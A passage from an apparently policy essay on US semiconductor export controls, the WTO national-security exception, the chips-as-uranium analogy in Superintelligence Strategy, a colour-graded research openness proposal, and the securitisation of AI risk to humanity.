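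The United States lost under this approach in December 2022, when panels found that its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium fell outside the exception. The Office of the United States Trade Representative replied that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" such decisions (USTR, 2022). In January 2023 the United States said it would appeal, according to Mondaq's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*. The WTO's appeal body had no members left because the United States had blocked appointments to it. The trade law blog post *National Security Disputes, Non-Violation Nullification or Impairment, and Authoritative Interpretations* (2023) calls this an appeal "into the void". Such an appeal stops a ruling from taking effect.

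In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to formally adopt its reading of the security exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the proposal, under which each government would decide for itself both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the three circumstances existed. A panel would only record that the government had invoked the exception. The Centre for European Reform (2026) reports that the ministerial meeting in Cameroon that month failed, with members deeply divided over reform.

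In 2022, China filed a WTO complaint about the US chip controls. Washington says the WTO cannot review them, and the dispute is still unresolved. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the rules that China says the United States broke, including the ban on export restrictions and the duty to treat trading partners equally.

If a panel did apply the 2019 test, the result would be hard to predict. The American argument that civilian buyers pass chips to the army fits the category of military supply. But the treaty limits that category to trade carried on "for the purpose of" supplying the military, which doesn't describe a sale to a shopping website very well. Washington could also claim an emergency, though it would have to explain why the two governments were negotiating trade truces during it. Caps on chips for friendly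 countries would be harder to defend on either ground. The GATT barely applies to a ban on joint research, because it covers goods.

Even the 2019 test is much less strict than Floyd's, since a measure can be plausible and still cause far more harm than it prevents. The American reading sets almost no limits. It would make a legal rule of Wæver's 1995 definition of a security problem as whatever elites declare to be one, although he meant the definition partly as a warning. It would also give China the same freedom to restrict rare earths.

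### Chips like uranium, research like traffic lights

Two proposals try to define in advance which exchanges are threats, so that officials don't have to argue over each sale or project. One is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2018 commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced chips to uranium, noting that states which controlled uranium could limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They want governments to know where high-end chips are, track shipments and stop smuggling.

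AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that both are physical goods that few countries can make and inspectors can count. But inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and nobody can say how many H100 chips make a weapon. Reactor fuel is also much less enriched than bomb material, whereas civilian and military users want the same chips. Finally, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounce the bomb and accept inspections, while the chip controls offer China nothing similar in return.

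The analogy also gives only limited support to a ban on sales to China. Hendrycks and colleagues use it mainly to argue for keeping chips from terrorists and "small pariah states", an aim they think all nations share. For great powers they rely on deterrence. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If China is one of the powers that should help guard the chips, the comparison with a terrorist trying to buy uranium does not fit it.

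Caroline Wagner and Denis Simon propose grading research fields by colour in the Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration* (2026). Experts would assess what kind of harm joint work in a field could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A field is green, and fully open, if all three risks are low, as in pure mathematics and climate science. It is yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two are high or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic. Red work is classified or restricted to Americans. Scientific societies would run the process, with government officials as observers, and review the grades every year.

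This would bring back the 1985 habit of judging the subject instead of the partner's employer. It would also assure scientists that certain projects are safe, which they can't be sure of now. But the brief is unclear on the main question, whether the yellow category covers work with China. It limits the category to allies in one place, but elsewhere urges Americans to work with China in fields where China leads. One such field is chemistry, in which Chinese institutions hold all ten top places in one ranking.

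The brief also rates AI and semiconductors red, pending a closer look at their subfields. It suggests that theoretical machine learning could move to yellow or green, while autonomous targeting would stay red. Until experts agreed on the details, an American professor and a Chinese colleague who wanted to publish a new training method would have less freedom than they do under the fundamental research exclusion. A mathematician's work on optimisation might be moved from green to red because a grant application mentioned neural networks. The plan would probably do the most good in fields such as chemistry and, at first, the least in AI.

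### When humanity is the thing in danger

In 1995 Wæver wrote that the concept of security refers to the state and that "international security" did not exist as a concept. He and Buzan widened the theory in 2009 with macrosecuritisation, in which people claim that something larger than a state is under threat, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. If the claim succeeds, many governments use it to rank their other security problems. During the Cold War, local conflicts across the world became part of a struggle between two ways of life. People have also claimed that nuclear war and climate change threaten the whole species.

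The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that great powers often fail to act on dangers to humanity because rivalry leads each of them to put its national security first. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Both governments could agree that the bomb endangered everyone, but they distrusted each other too much to give it up.

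Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if one state loses control of a very powerful AI system, it endangers all the others. If they are right, a state has a reason to share safety methods with a rival, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans. It also has a reason to restrict chips, since fewer laboratories could then build a dangerous system. Which policy is better depends on whether the rival would use shared knowledge to be more careful or to move faster, and on whether the controls would slow the most dangerous projects or only the foreign ones.

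Humanity easily passes Floyd's test of deserving protection, so her other conditions become more important. A speaker who claims to be saving everyone can justify very severe measures, including attacks on data centres, even though these harm some of the people the speaker claims to protect. One test of such a claim is whether the speaker would accept the same limits at home. An uncontrollable AI system would be as dangerous in California as in Beijing, so a government that restricts only its rival's chips is still mainly protecting its own position.
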